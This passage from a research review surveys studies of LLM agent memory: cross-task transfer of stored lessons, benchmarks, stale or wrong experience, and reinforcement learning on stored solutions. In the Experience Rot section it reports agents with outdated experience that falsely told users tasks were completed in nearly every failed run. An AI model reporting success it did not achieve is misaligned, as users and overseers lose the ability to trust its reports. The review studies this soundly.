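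More general memories performed better overall. With this model, trajectories lowered the score on two benchmarks, while insights lowered none. With DeepSeek V3.2, insights raised the overall score by 2.6 points but lowered the Aider Polyglot score by one point. With Qwen3-Coder, they raised the overall score by 1.8 points, but scores on two benchmarks did not change.

These differences are small. The 3.7-point gain from insights corresponds to about 18 more solved tasks out of 491. The 8.3-point gain on MLGym-Bench, which looks like the largest in the table, corresponds to one more solved task, since the scores imply that there were only 12 tasks.

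In one example, an agent reused a lesson from one kind of programming in another. While solving competition problems, it stored a lesson titled "Create quick self-contained tests using an inline Python heredoc to validate fixes". (A heredoc is a way to run a few lines of code directly from the command line.) The system later retrieved this lesson for a bug in Django, a large web framework. The lesson contains nothing about Django, but the agent followed it and fixed the bug, which it had failed to do without memory.

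Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify why transferred insights had helped in cases like this. By its classification, only 5.5% of the benefit came from an algorithm or a similar solution idea. Most came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes and checking the required output format. A language model's explanation of another model's success is weak evidence by itself, but Yu and colleagues found something similar in customer service, where the useful part of the archive was also a way of working.

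To separate the effect of generality from that of format, they compared insights that let a model easily guess the original task with insights that did not. The more general group scored 53.4% and the more specific group 52.3%. This result also favors general insights, but a gap of about one point is only weak evidence.

They also report that, on three of the benchmarks, agents scored 63.0% with memories from other benchmarks, 60.1% with ReasoningBank drawing on the same benchmark, and 58.4% with no memory. Pool size may explain the surprising advantage of memories from other benchmarks. The cross-benchmark pool held 431 memories, compared with 97 in ReasoningBank's, and the researchers found that larger pools work better.

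When a language model chose the three most helpful memories from 20 candidates, the score on these benchmarks was 59.8%, below the 63.0% from plain embedding search. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because it's hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know later.

### Which archives suit which tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, compare 15 memory methods, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of the benchmark tests whether experience from earlier tasks helps with later ones. No method was best everywhere. ReasoningBank did well with tools and on the web, but its results varied a lot between kinds of task:

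| Task type | No memory | ReasoningBank | Keyword search of past records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing files | 64.0% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Controlling a vehicle | 36.0% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Trading shares | 54.0% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| Booking travel | 26.0% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Answering questions from websites | 61.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| ALFWorld: putting an object somewhere | 93.5% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
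| ALFWorld: cleaning an object first | 56.8% | 81.1% | 62.2% |

BM25, the method in the last column, is decades older than language-model agents. It finds past records that share words with the new task, and it did better than ReasoningBank at controlling a vehicle. In such tasks, the agent repeatedly makes similar calls to the same tools, so an old record may contain almost exactly what it needs. Distilling a lesson from the record can then remove useful detail.

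In these tests, the archive came from the same group of tasks. Wang and colleagues also built archives in one environment, froze them, and used them in another. Transfer between tool-use domains was mostly positive. They suggest that these domains share a pattern of decisions, in which the agent checks the current state, uses one tool's output to choose the next call, and verifies the result. Transfer between types of ALFWorld chore was less stable and often had no effect or a negative one.

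This result counts against judging the similarity of tasks by their subject. Two tasks are similar for an agent when the same decisions lead to success in both. Trading shares and controlling a vehicle, which have little in common as subjects, may therefore be more alike for an agent than cleaning a plate and heating one, even though the last two take place in the same simulated kitchen.

Another part of EvoMemBench tests whether agents retain knowledge from a series of questions about the same background material. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps on hard questions and can hurt on easy ones. On the hard questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0% without memory and 13.0% with the best memory method. On the easy questions, the model scored 52.1% without memory, and no memory method exceeded 50.0%.

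But the researchers sorted the material into easy and hard by DeepSeek-V3.2's score without memory. Some of the material will be in the hard group because the model was unlucky, and some in the easy group because it was lucky, so a second run without memory would tend to score higher on the hard group and lower on the easy one. The score of exactly 0% suggests that they used the same run to sort the material and as the baseline. If so, at least part of the pattern would appear even if memory had no effect.

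### When a useful lesson is known to exist

An archive may fail to help because the earlier tasks contained nothing useful. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed *EvoAgentBench* to rule out this explanation. They collected several models' attempts at tasks in web research, algorithms, software engineering and office work, and extracted the procedures that these attempts depended on. They then linked tasks that need the same procedure and divided them into 528 practice tasks and 267 test tasks. Every test task shares at least one procedure with a practice task, but no task appears in both sets.

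The researchers ran each method with three models and two kinds of agent software in four domains, for a total of 24 combinations. Besides ReasoningBank, they tested *Memento*, which retrieves the most similar past case, and *GEPA*, which uses practice results to improve one general prompt for all tasks. As a reference, they also tested skills drawn from their own analysis of the practice tasks, using their own labels to choose the right ones for each test task.

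| Method | Average gain with each model, in points | Combinations with a loss, out of 24 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | −2.4, +1.5, −0.7 | 7 | −36.3 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6, +2.4, +0.4 | 6 | −10.9 |
| GEPA | +1.2, +3.5, +5.7 | 4 | −12.3 |
| Reference skills | +7.5, +10.5, +5.8 | 0 | +0.4 |

The models, in order, are Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B.

ReasoningBank helped on average, but the effect depended on the set-up. With Qwen3.5-27B, its lessons lowered the software engineering score by 5.4 points in one kind of agent software and raised it by 7.2 in the other. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points in that domain, so some of the smaller losses may be noise. The fall of 36.3 points with Memento is far too large for that. It also happened in software engineering, where a past case can look very similar and still need a different repair. (The next section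 looks at how stored experience does harm.)

Lessons didn't reliably save work either. Agents running on Gemma needed over a third more turns when they used ReasoningBank, although Ouyang and colleagues had found that it saved work with the models they tested.

The reference skills, which came from other models' attempts at the practice tasks, improved the score in every combination. So the practice tasks contained useful experience, even for models that had not produced it. Gao and colleagues conclude that automatic methods fail either to extract that experience or to find it at the right time.

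The comparison doesn't show which of these matters more, because the reference had an advantage in both. Its skills came from a process with access to the correct answers for the practice tasks, and people labeled which skills matched each test task. Labeling ReasoningBank's own lessons the same way would help separate the two. If its scores then rose to the level of the reference, search would be the main problem.

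### Gains that don't isolate transfer

Given the EvoAgentBench results, any claim of reliable transfer deserves a close look. In *Mem2Evolve*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present an agent that stores lessons, tools it has written and descriptions of specialist agents. When it lacks a suitable tool, it uses lessons from earlier attempts to write one. They claim that the agent reuses its memory effectively across different kinds of task.

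Across eight benchmarks, the agent averaged 70.2%. The best comparison method that learns only from experience averaged 58.4%, and the best that only creates tools or agents averaged 63.8%. On every benchmark, the agent equalled or beat every compared method with a result for the full set. These scores therefore give no evidence that its memory does harm overall.

But they don't show that transfer is harmless, because a lesson could mislead the agent on some tasks while its new tools more than made up for the loss. Tools clearly matter a lot. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the agent scored 76.3%, while the best method that learns only from experience scored 19.8%. GAIA alone accounts for about 60% of the difference in their averages. To test for harm, one would have to keep the tools, remove the lessons learned on other kinds of task, and count the tasks that the agent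 failed with those lessons but solved without them.

Measuring progress by repeating the same tasks raises a different problem. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes several agents that pool their lessons. After each task, the system turns the attempt into a lesson about a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid. It removes the question and the answer before sharing the lesson, though each agent can keep a more detailed version for itself. Li and colleagues report that cumulative task success rises as the agents repeat the tasks.

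On the second pass, however, an agent can retrieve a lesson from its earlier attempt at the same task. Even if the lesson doesn't include the answer, a note about which strategy failed makes the next attempt easier. This local correction could make performance rise across passes even if none of the lessons helped with any other task.

The rise in cumulative success might not depend on lessons. If the measure counts every task that an agent has solved at least once, it would also rise for the puzzle-solver in the first section, which never learns. Ruling this out would require the reset baseline and held-out tasks described in that section.

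## Experience Rot and Memory Tax: when stored experience makes agents worse

Lessons can mislead an agent when the new task differs too much from the old one, as in some of the transfer tests above. Stored experience can also do harm when the two tasks are almost identical. The agent's tools may have changed since it stored the experience, or the experience may have been wrong from the start. Even when it is correct and current, a memory system that condenses it may drop the detail the agent needs.

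### A tool that changes without notice

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when an agent learns to use a tool and the tool then changes. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. One version of the calendar expects participants in a field named "attendees", and the other expects them in "guests". A test might run like this:

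1. The agent schedules an event and puts the participants in "attendees". The calendar stores them correctly.
2. The calendar switches to the other version. Nobody tells the agent, but the tool definition in its prompt now lists "guests".
3. The user asks for another event, and the agent fills in "attendees" again.
4. The calendar accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores an event without participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

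Other tests changed the meaning of a number, as happens in real software. Python, for example, counts Monday as day 0 of the week, while JavaScript starts with Sunday. The tool definition gave only the range, such as 0 to 6, so the agent had to look up the meaning in the documentation, which it could search at any time. In the hardest tests, the documentation also gave only the range, and the user explained the meaning in the earlier request but not in the later one.

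Every agent with experience had first completed a similar task correctly. Its experience was *valid* if the service then stayed the same and *outdated* if the service changed. The table shows average success on the final task for six models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What differs, and where the agent can find it | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
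| Field or value, in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Field or value, only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number, missing from the documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |

In the last row, agents without experience had to guess. They did well when the service followed the usual convention, such as January as month 1. Valid experience was most useful here, and it would be worth keeping even with some risk of a change. If a share p of tasks comes after a silent change, an agent with experience succeeds 100 − 77p percent of the time. That falls below 63% only when p exceeds about 0.48, or nearly half of all tasks. In the first two rows, experience could not raise success because agents without it already succeeded every time.

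This calculation treats all failures alike, but these failures are hard to notice. When given complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed 348 times and reported completing the task in 347 of those runs.

### Why heavier use makes agents check less

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched it before their first change to the stored data in at most 6% of runs. In one run, a GLM agent noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

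The problem grew with practice. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. The share that searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero. Agents with valid experience still succeeded in at least 97% of runs, so the decline was not simply due to the longer history.

Xu and colleagues have not established why agents stop checking, but another of their experiments suggests that agents may be copying the steps in the earlier task. The researchers wrote that task themselves and included a step in which the agent reads the stored event back to confirm it. On the final task, 84% of agents then read the result back, and 88% succeeded despite the change. Without that step in the history, 17% read the result back and 58% succeeded.

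So agents copy the way they worked as well as the call they made. An agent's own history often contains no check, because the first call worked. Ten such tasks give the model ten examples of going straight to the call, and none in which the call stopped working. (This also means that tests with carefully hand-written histories can make agents look safer than they are.)

### Four ways to store the experience

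In those tests the earlier task stayed in the conversation. To compare other forms of storage, the researchers used tasks that the agent can hardly do without its memory. In the earlier task, the user says that two people are "my review panel". Later, the user asks the agent to invite the review panel without naming them. The agent's experience reached the second task in one of four forms:

- **Conversation:** the whole earlier exchange stays in the prompt.
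- **Memory file:** the agent writes itself a note, which appears in the prompt of a new session.
- **Retrieved memory:** a search supplies only the three entries from the note that best match the request.
- **Skill:** the agent writes a reusable Python script and keeps it together with a note.

| Form of storage | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 7% | 100% | 47% |
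| Memory file | 7% | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved memory | 10% | 96% | 76% |
| Skill | 3% | 91% | 61% |

Outdated experience works better than no experience here only because the agent needs to know who is on the panel. In at least 95% of runs, the agent's first attempt contained the right information, but often in a form that the service no longer accepted.

Notes did less damage than the full conversation. Xu and colleagues did not test why, but agents with notes searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs compared with 2% for agents with the conversation. Most notes still contained the old field or value, which appeared in 60% to 73% of the memory files and 92% of the notes that came with a skill.

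### Checking the documentation or the result

The researchers then tried to help agents that had outdated experience in their conversation:

| What they added | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 and 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | Not tested | 4.0 |
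| The same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 and 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 and 10.6 |
| Service returns what it has stored | 79% | Not tested | 4.6 |

The instruction to read the documentation backfired when it was in the *system prompt*, the general instructions at the start of a conversation. Agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final tasks. They probably treated the old documentation, already in the conversation, as further support for the old call. When the same instruction came with the final request, every agent searched, but searching could not help if the documentation lacked the answer.

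Reading back the result works in both settings because the stored event shows whether the request succeeded. However, it adds a lot of overhead relative to the roughly three calls per task that agents with valid experience needed. Having the service return what it stored adds less overhead but is less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong record and did not try again.

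The tests used small artificial services with one silent change each, and the agents ran in a very simple loop. Agent software with its own checking steps might do better. The researchers also suggest that services reject unknown fields, which would turn a silent change into an error message, but they did not test this.

### Rewriting old trajectories

Outdated commands also explain a failure in ALFWorld, the simulated household from earlier sections. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only successful past trajectories, which a search had matched to the new task. With Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1%.

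The trajectories used the command format of MemP, an earlier memory system, but the simulator now required a newer one. It is as if the simulator had once accepted "put plate on table" and now accepted only "move plate to table". An agent that copied the old command would make no progress, even if its plan was sound.

To repair this, Li and colleagues built MATE, which processes the trajectories after the search and before the agent sees them. MATE removes old instructions, breaks each trajectory into short records of a condition, an action and its effect, and replaces outdated commands using a fixed list. It makes no extra model calls. The researchers also tested parts of this process separately on 134 tasks:

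| Past experience in the prompt | Average length in tokens | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Trajectories cut short | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full trajectories with commands updated | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| List of updated commands only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

For the smaller model, shortening the trajectories recovered only 3 points, while updating the commands recovered 62, even though the update changed just 19 of 877 lines. The larger model gained from both. A bare list of commands did about as well as MATE's fuller records, so most of MATE's benefit seems to come from the updated commands. MATE's gain over using no past experience was statistically significant only for the larger model.

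Using trajectories in the current format removed this risk. Full trajectories raised the 14B model's score to 79.9%, and MATE raised it to 76.9%. This fits the Traj-Bootstrap results, in which agents on the same simulator improved by using trajectories they had recently collected. On TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks, full trajectories beat MATE by up to 4.9 points, probably because short records lose the connections between distant parts of a plan.

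MATE also needs someone to supply the list of replacements. That is easy when a developer knows that a format has changed, but no such list exists after the kind of silent change that Xu and colleagues studied.

### How one wrong entry spreads

Experience that was wrong from the start can do lasting harm, because agents imitate what they retrieve. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, a pattern that Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call *experience-following* in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. If the system then stores the new output, an error can pass from one entry to the next.

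An invented example shows how. Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital records and stores every answer, right or wrong.

1. The agent has to count the patients admitted with pneumonia. The database has one row per hospital stay, so a patient who came in twice has two rows. The agent counts the rows and reports 120 patients instead of 100.
2. Another question asks how many patients had asthma. The search returns the pneumonia entry, so the agent copies its query, changes the diagnosis, and reports 90 patients instead of 75.
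3. A third question asks for the average cost per asthma patient. The search returns both earlier entries, which appear to confirm each other. The agent divides the total of $900,000 by 90 and reports $10,000 instead of $12,000.

After three rounds, the archive contains three wrong entries, and the error has spread from counts to costs. Deleting the pneumonia entry would leave the other two in place. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls it *propagation* when an old error influences new behaviour, and *reproduction* when the agent also stores that behaviour as a new lesson.

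Experience-following alone doesn't prove that agents copy errors, since similar questions often have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence with an agent that predicts the path a car should take. They kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct paths. The agent did better immediately. In the setting where the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time, as one would expect if errors were building up.

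Lessons can preserve errors too. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. A wrong lesson may also keep the agent from discovering its mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that wrongly concludes a tool always fails with a certain setting will stop using that setting, so it never sees evidence to the contrary. (A later section describes research agents that get stuck on early conclusions.)

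None of this requires an attacker. In an experiment in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent wrote to its own store in good faith, based on what it had read there, and the store still became 99% false.

### Blocking and deleting bad entries

The obvious remedy is to check each attempt before storing it. Xiong and colleagues tested this with the driving agent, an agent that queries health records, and one that identifies attacks on computer networks. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The strictest check compared each attempt with the correct answer, as a stand-in for careful human review.

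| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Model-approved attempts, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Strictly checked attempts, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

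All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they kept a fixed archive, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. The strict check helped every agent. A language model's approval was less reliable, and on the driving tasks the agent did worse with it than with a fixed archive. Random mistakes by the simulated judges in the ReasoningBank tests did much less harm.

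The last two rows add a rule that removes entries after they have been in use for a while. If the agent has retrieved an entry f times, and uⱼ is the score of the j-th task in which it did so, the system deletes the entry when

f > n and (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

Here n is a minimum number of uses and β is the lowest acceptable average. In the conference version of the paper, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the later scores as free quality labels for the archive. The rule can remove even a correct entry if that entry works poorly as an example.

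With n = 1 and β = 0.5, the rule would delete the pneumonia entry after the third question, because the agent used it twice and failed both times. It would keep the asthma entry, which the agent has used only once, and the cost entry, which it has not used yet. The system can remove either one only after it has led the agent to fail more tasks. A strict check would have stopped the error at the first question.

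Deletion also depends on good scores. When a language model did the scoring, deletion reduced success by 3 points on the driving tasks and nearly 8 on network attacks. *Beyond Self-Reflection* proposes a different safeguard, in which a separate model writes each lesson and the system stores it only if several reviewers all approve.

### When simple retrieval does better

The harm is less obvious when a memory system stores correct experience but organises it badly. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) measures this harm by comparing memory systems with simple retrieval from the original records. A memory system's *benefit* is the number of tasks that only it solves, and its *tax* is the number that only simple retrieval solves. If the tax is larger than the benefit, the memory system solves fewer tasks overall than simple retrieval does.

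To test experience from past tasks, the researchers used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on six benchmarks. Each system built its archive from practice tasks, and the researchers froze the archive before testing on new ones. Simple retrieval found the two past tasks with the most similar descriptions and put their full trajectories into the prompt. Besides ReasoningBank, the memory systems were MemP, which distils workflows; G-Memory, which links insights and past attempts in a graph; and SkillPro, which refines a collection of skills.

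| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Mind2Web | BigCodeBench | AppWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 61.0 |
| Two similar past tasks | 73.1 | 38.4 | 45.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 69.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 | 34.3 | 49.9 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| MemP | 76.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 62.0 |
| G-Memory | 73.9 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 | 22.6 | 78.0 |
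| SkillPro | 47.0 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 55.0 |

The memory systems scored below simple retrieval in 14 of 24 comparisons and above it in 9. They did worst on programming (BigCodeBench) and on using apps through code (AppWorld), where no system beat simple retrieval. An old program contains exact function calls, which a general lesson may leave out. The clearest exception was G-Memory, which beat simple retrieval by 9 points on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench.

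On WebShop, an online shopping simulation, agents with any form of memory scored below the agent without memory. He and colleagues point out that distilled memory can beat simple retrieval on web tasks, but MemP beat simple retrieval on WebShop only because it lowered the score less. Across the six benchmarks, the four memory systems scored below the agent without memory in 13 of 24 comparisons.

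Elaborate memory can also use many tokens. On ALFWorld, SkillPro used about 1.2 million tokens per task, including its share of the tokens used to build the archive. Simple retrieval used 235,000 and scored 26 points higher.

Some of the small differences are probably noise, since τ²-Bench had only 100 test tasks and BigCodeBench 148. A model this small may also write poor lessons. In the previous section, ReasoningBank helped much larger models, so these results don't show that distilled lessons fail in general.

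He and colleagues examined the causes more closely in systems that remember conversations. In one case, a user mentioned that 500 points at a shop would earn a $5 discount. The memory system stored the points and the discount offer but not the amount, and the agent later answered $1. In other cases, the system kept the information but split it up, buried it in unrelated text or reworded it, which made it harder to find by search.

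Their remedy is to search the original records alongside the condensed memory. On LongMemEval-s, a test of questions about long chat histories, this raised three systems' scores from 73.6% to 82.8%, 73.4% to 76.4%, and 75.0% to 80.0%. Simple retrieval with two rounds of searching scored 81.4% by itself, so most of the improvement may come from the original records. On a test of users' preferences, all three combinations slightly outperformed simple retrieval, which suggests that the condensed memory can also help. The researchers tested the remedy only on conversations, not on lessons or skills from past tasks.

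## ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover: reinforcement learning on stored solutions

Most of the agents described so far kept their weights fixed and reused past work through the prompt. Lu and colleagues also hoped that an agent's stored solutions could be used for reinforcement learning, as in Go-Explore's second phase. Several groups have since tried this with language models, often on problems where a program can score any answer but nobody knows the best one.

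### A database of programs

The archive in these systems follows the design of AlphaEvolve, a closed system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025. (A later section covers its effect on the training of Google's own models.) The user supplies a simple starting program, a description of the problem, and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a *parent* program from its database, along with a few other stored programs.
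2. A language model reads these programs and their scores, and proposes edits to the parent.
3. The system runs the edited program, called the *child*, and scores its result.
4. The child goes into the database, where it can become a parent later.

OpenEvolve, an open-source version, prevents copies of the current best program from filling the database. It groups programs into cells by features such as complexity and keeps only the best program in each cell, much as Go-Explore kept the best route to each part of a game. It also divides the programs into *islands*, which develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs.

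### The mathematical problems

In *circle packing*, the program has to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles may differ in size but must not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii.

The *first autocorrelation inequality* asks for a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its score, which should be as low as possible, is

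max (f ∗ f)(t) / (∫ f(x) dx)², where (f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx

If f is scaled so that the area under it is 1, it can be treated as a probability distribution, and f ∗ f is then the distribution of the sum of two numbers drawn independently from it. The aim is to make the maximum of f ∗ f as low as possible. A flat f scores 2, while the best function that people had found scored about 1.5098. Each function gives an upper bound on a constant that mathematicians use to study sets of whole numbers.

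In the *second* inequality, a function f scores higher the closer f ∗ f comes to a flat-topped block, which would score 1. The *third* resembles the first but allows f to be negative and uses the largest absolute value of f ∗ f. In the *Hadamard* problem, the program fills a 29 × 29 grid with 1s and −1s to make its determinant as large as possible.

### Updating the weights as well

AlphaEvolve leaves its language models unchanged, however many programs it stores. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds reinforcement learning to the cycle. Its two models have 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, both far smaller than the models AlphaEvolve uses. Its database holds up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve's usual settings.

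At each step, the system picks 32 parents and the model writes 16 edits of each, which makes 512 new programs. The system scores them, stores the valid ones, and updates the weights using *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, here the 16 edits of one parent. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the attempt's *advantage* is

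Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here is an invented group of four edits to a circle-packing program that scored 2.4:

| Child program | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a better packing | 2.5 | +0.70 |
| Finds a worse packing | 2.3 | +0.51 |
| Finds another worse packing | 2.3 | +0.51 |
| Produces overlapping circles | −0.1 | −1.73 |

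The mean reward is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.07. The second and third programs are worse than their parent, but the update still reinforces them because the fourth program's low reward pulls the mean below theirs. The one program that improves on its parent gets only slightly more reinforcement.

Invalid solutions get a penalty of −0.1, programs that crash or run out of time get −0.2, unchanged copies get −0.3, and responses without a usable edit get −0.4. The system also penalises copies of any program in the database, because a model in training could otherwise memorise a strong program and keep submitting it.

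In the first section's notation, both the archive Mₜ and the weights θₜ now change after each step. Running the same system with frozen weights makes it possible to measure what the weight updates add.

### What reinforcement learning added

Wang and colleagues ran each version three times. They gave the frozen versions more steps, 100 instead of 65 for the 8B model and three times as many for the 1.5B model, which partly makes up for the compute that training uses. The table shows average final scores:

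| Model and problem | Better score | Frozen weights | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, circle packing | Higher | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| 8B, second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.9418 | 0.9444 |
| 8B, third autocorrelation | Lower | 1.5491 | 1.5210 |
| 8B, Hadamard | Higher | 0.5515 | 0.5696 |
| 1.5B, circle packing | Higher | 2.0991 | 2.3498 |
| 1.5B, third autocorrelation | Lower | 1.6766 | 1.6412 |
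| 1.5B, Hadamard | Higher | 0.4920 | 0.4808 |

Training improved six of the seven averages. In the last row, the frozen model was slightly ahead, but only because it ran for three times as many steps. After the same number of steps as the trained model, it had reached only 0.3264. Each version had only three runs, so luck also affects the averages. On the second autocorrelation inequality, one trained run finished below two of the three frozen runs.

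How the database is organised seems to matter as much as training. When the researchers replaced the cells and islands with a simple ranking by score, the trained 1.5B model averaged only 2.05 on circle packing, about the same as the frozen model with the full database. A large database helped only in long runs. Until the model had written about 20,000 programs, a small database often did better because the system returned to its best programs more often. After that, runs with a small database hardly improved, while those with a large one kept improving. Intelligent Go-Explore had done better with a smaller archive, but its model had to choose among the stored states. Here each prompt includes only a few programs, so a large archive doesn't crowd it.

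### Two records

The 8B model found a circle packing that scores 2.63598308. AlphaEvolve's published result was 2.63586276, and another system, ShinkaEvolve, had reached 2.63598283. The improvement over ShinkaEvolve is in the seventh decimal place, and a later comparison lists a newer AlphaEvolve result that matches the 8B model's to six decimal places.

The scoring program allowed circles to overlap, or to stick out of the square, by up to a millionth (10⁻⁶). AlphaEvolve allows no overlap, so Wang and colleagues shrank the circles slightly to make the record valid under its stricter rule. Both the original and shrunken versions beat AlphaEvolve's published result. Under the looser rule, the best trained run scored 2.6359857 and the best frozen run 2.6359834. That gap is slightly smaller than the drop from 2.6359857 to the strict record, so the trained run may only have made better use of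 the tolerance.

ThetaEvolve's other record, 1.503133 on the first autocorrelation inequality (lower is better), involved no reinforcement learning. The frozen 8B model made small changes to AlphaEvolve's solution, which scored 1.503164. When it started from a weaker program, it reached only 1.5068.

### A model trained on circles, tested on other problems

The results so far all show improvement within one problem. To test whether the model had learned something more general, Wang and colleagues took the 1.5B model after 150 steps of its best circle-packing run and used it in the same system, with its weights frozen, on two problems it had not trained on. These were apparently the third autocorrelation inequality and the Hadamard problem, the only other problems in their main experiments with this model.

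They report that the circle-trained model scored significantly better on average than the original model on both problems. Its average often matched or exceeded that of models trained directly on those problems, though its best scores improved only slightly. They plot the gains without giving exact figures, but direct training had raised the average on the Hadamard problem from 0.33 to 0.48 after 100 steps and lowered it on the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, from 1.68 to 1.64 after 200.

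This is one of the more demanding transfer tests in this field because circle packing, step functions and grids of 1s and −1s have little in common mathematically. Most earlier tests used new tasks of the same type. The frozen original model is the reset baseline. A good circle-packing program doesn't help find a determinant, so the benefit must come from the changed weights and not from stored answers.

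But what did the model learn? One possibility is that it only learned to write edits in the required format. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the third autocorrelation inequality with a reward of 1 for any response that contained a usable edit and changed the program, however good or bad the result:

| Training on the third autocorrelation inequality | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
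| None | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| Reward for the correct format | 1.6783 | 1.6744 |
| Reward for the score | 1.6412 | 1.6053 |

Lower scores are better, so rewarding the format didn't help. But this control trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it doesn't show what carried over from circles to the other problems. The format reward also rewarded programs that crashed, while the normal reward penalised them. The circle-trained model may therefore have learned to write Python that runs correctly and finishes in time, which would help with any of these problems. That would still be transfer, but more modest than learning how to improve a solution. A better control would train a model by rewarding any program that produces a valid answer, then test it on the other problems.

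The second control removed the stored solutions from training. In this *static* version, the model always edited the original starting program. This version did much worse than ThetaEvolve with training and even worse than the frozen model with its database.

The researchers explain this in terms of probability. Suppose that reaching an excellent program takes five improvements, and that the model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one from the program before it. If it has to make all five at once, it succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. If it can save each improvement in a database and start from there, it needs about 500 attempts on average. Without stored solutions, the model almost never produces a success that training can reward. Like the format test, though, this control covers progress on one problem and doesn't measure how the learning transfers.

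The test also covers only one small model trained on one problem, and the researchers chose their best circle-packing run for it. A weaker run might transfer less. They did not repeat the test with the 8B model, which had less room to improve. When discussing the test, they say training "may enable" a transferable ability, but elsewhere they write that the model "indeed learns evolving capabilities" and that the training can generalise these across tasks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one such test. They also suggest training on several problems at once.

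### TTT-Discover: training for one best solution

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use a similar cycle but aim "to solve this very problem rather than generalize to other problems". Their method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. A run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, because the trained model will have to perform well many times. A discovery needs only one excellent answer, so it doesn't matter if most attempts are poor. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

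wᵢ = exp(β rᵢ) / average of exp(β r) over the group

An attempt's advantage is wᵢ − 1, apart from a penalty that keeps the model close to its original weights. A larger β gives the best attempt a greater share of the total weight. With β = 10, the four circle-packing programs above would have advantages of +2.15, −0.57, −0.57 and −1.00, so only the program that improved on its parent is now reinforced. In practice, the system adjusts β for each parent, because a high value early in training makes learning unstable and a low value later makes small improvements count too little.

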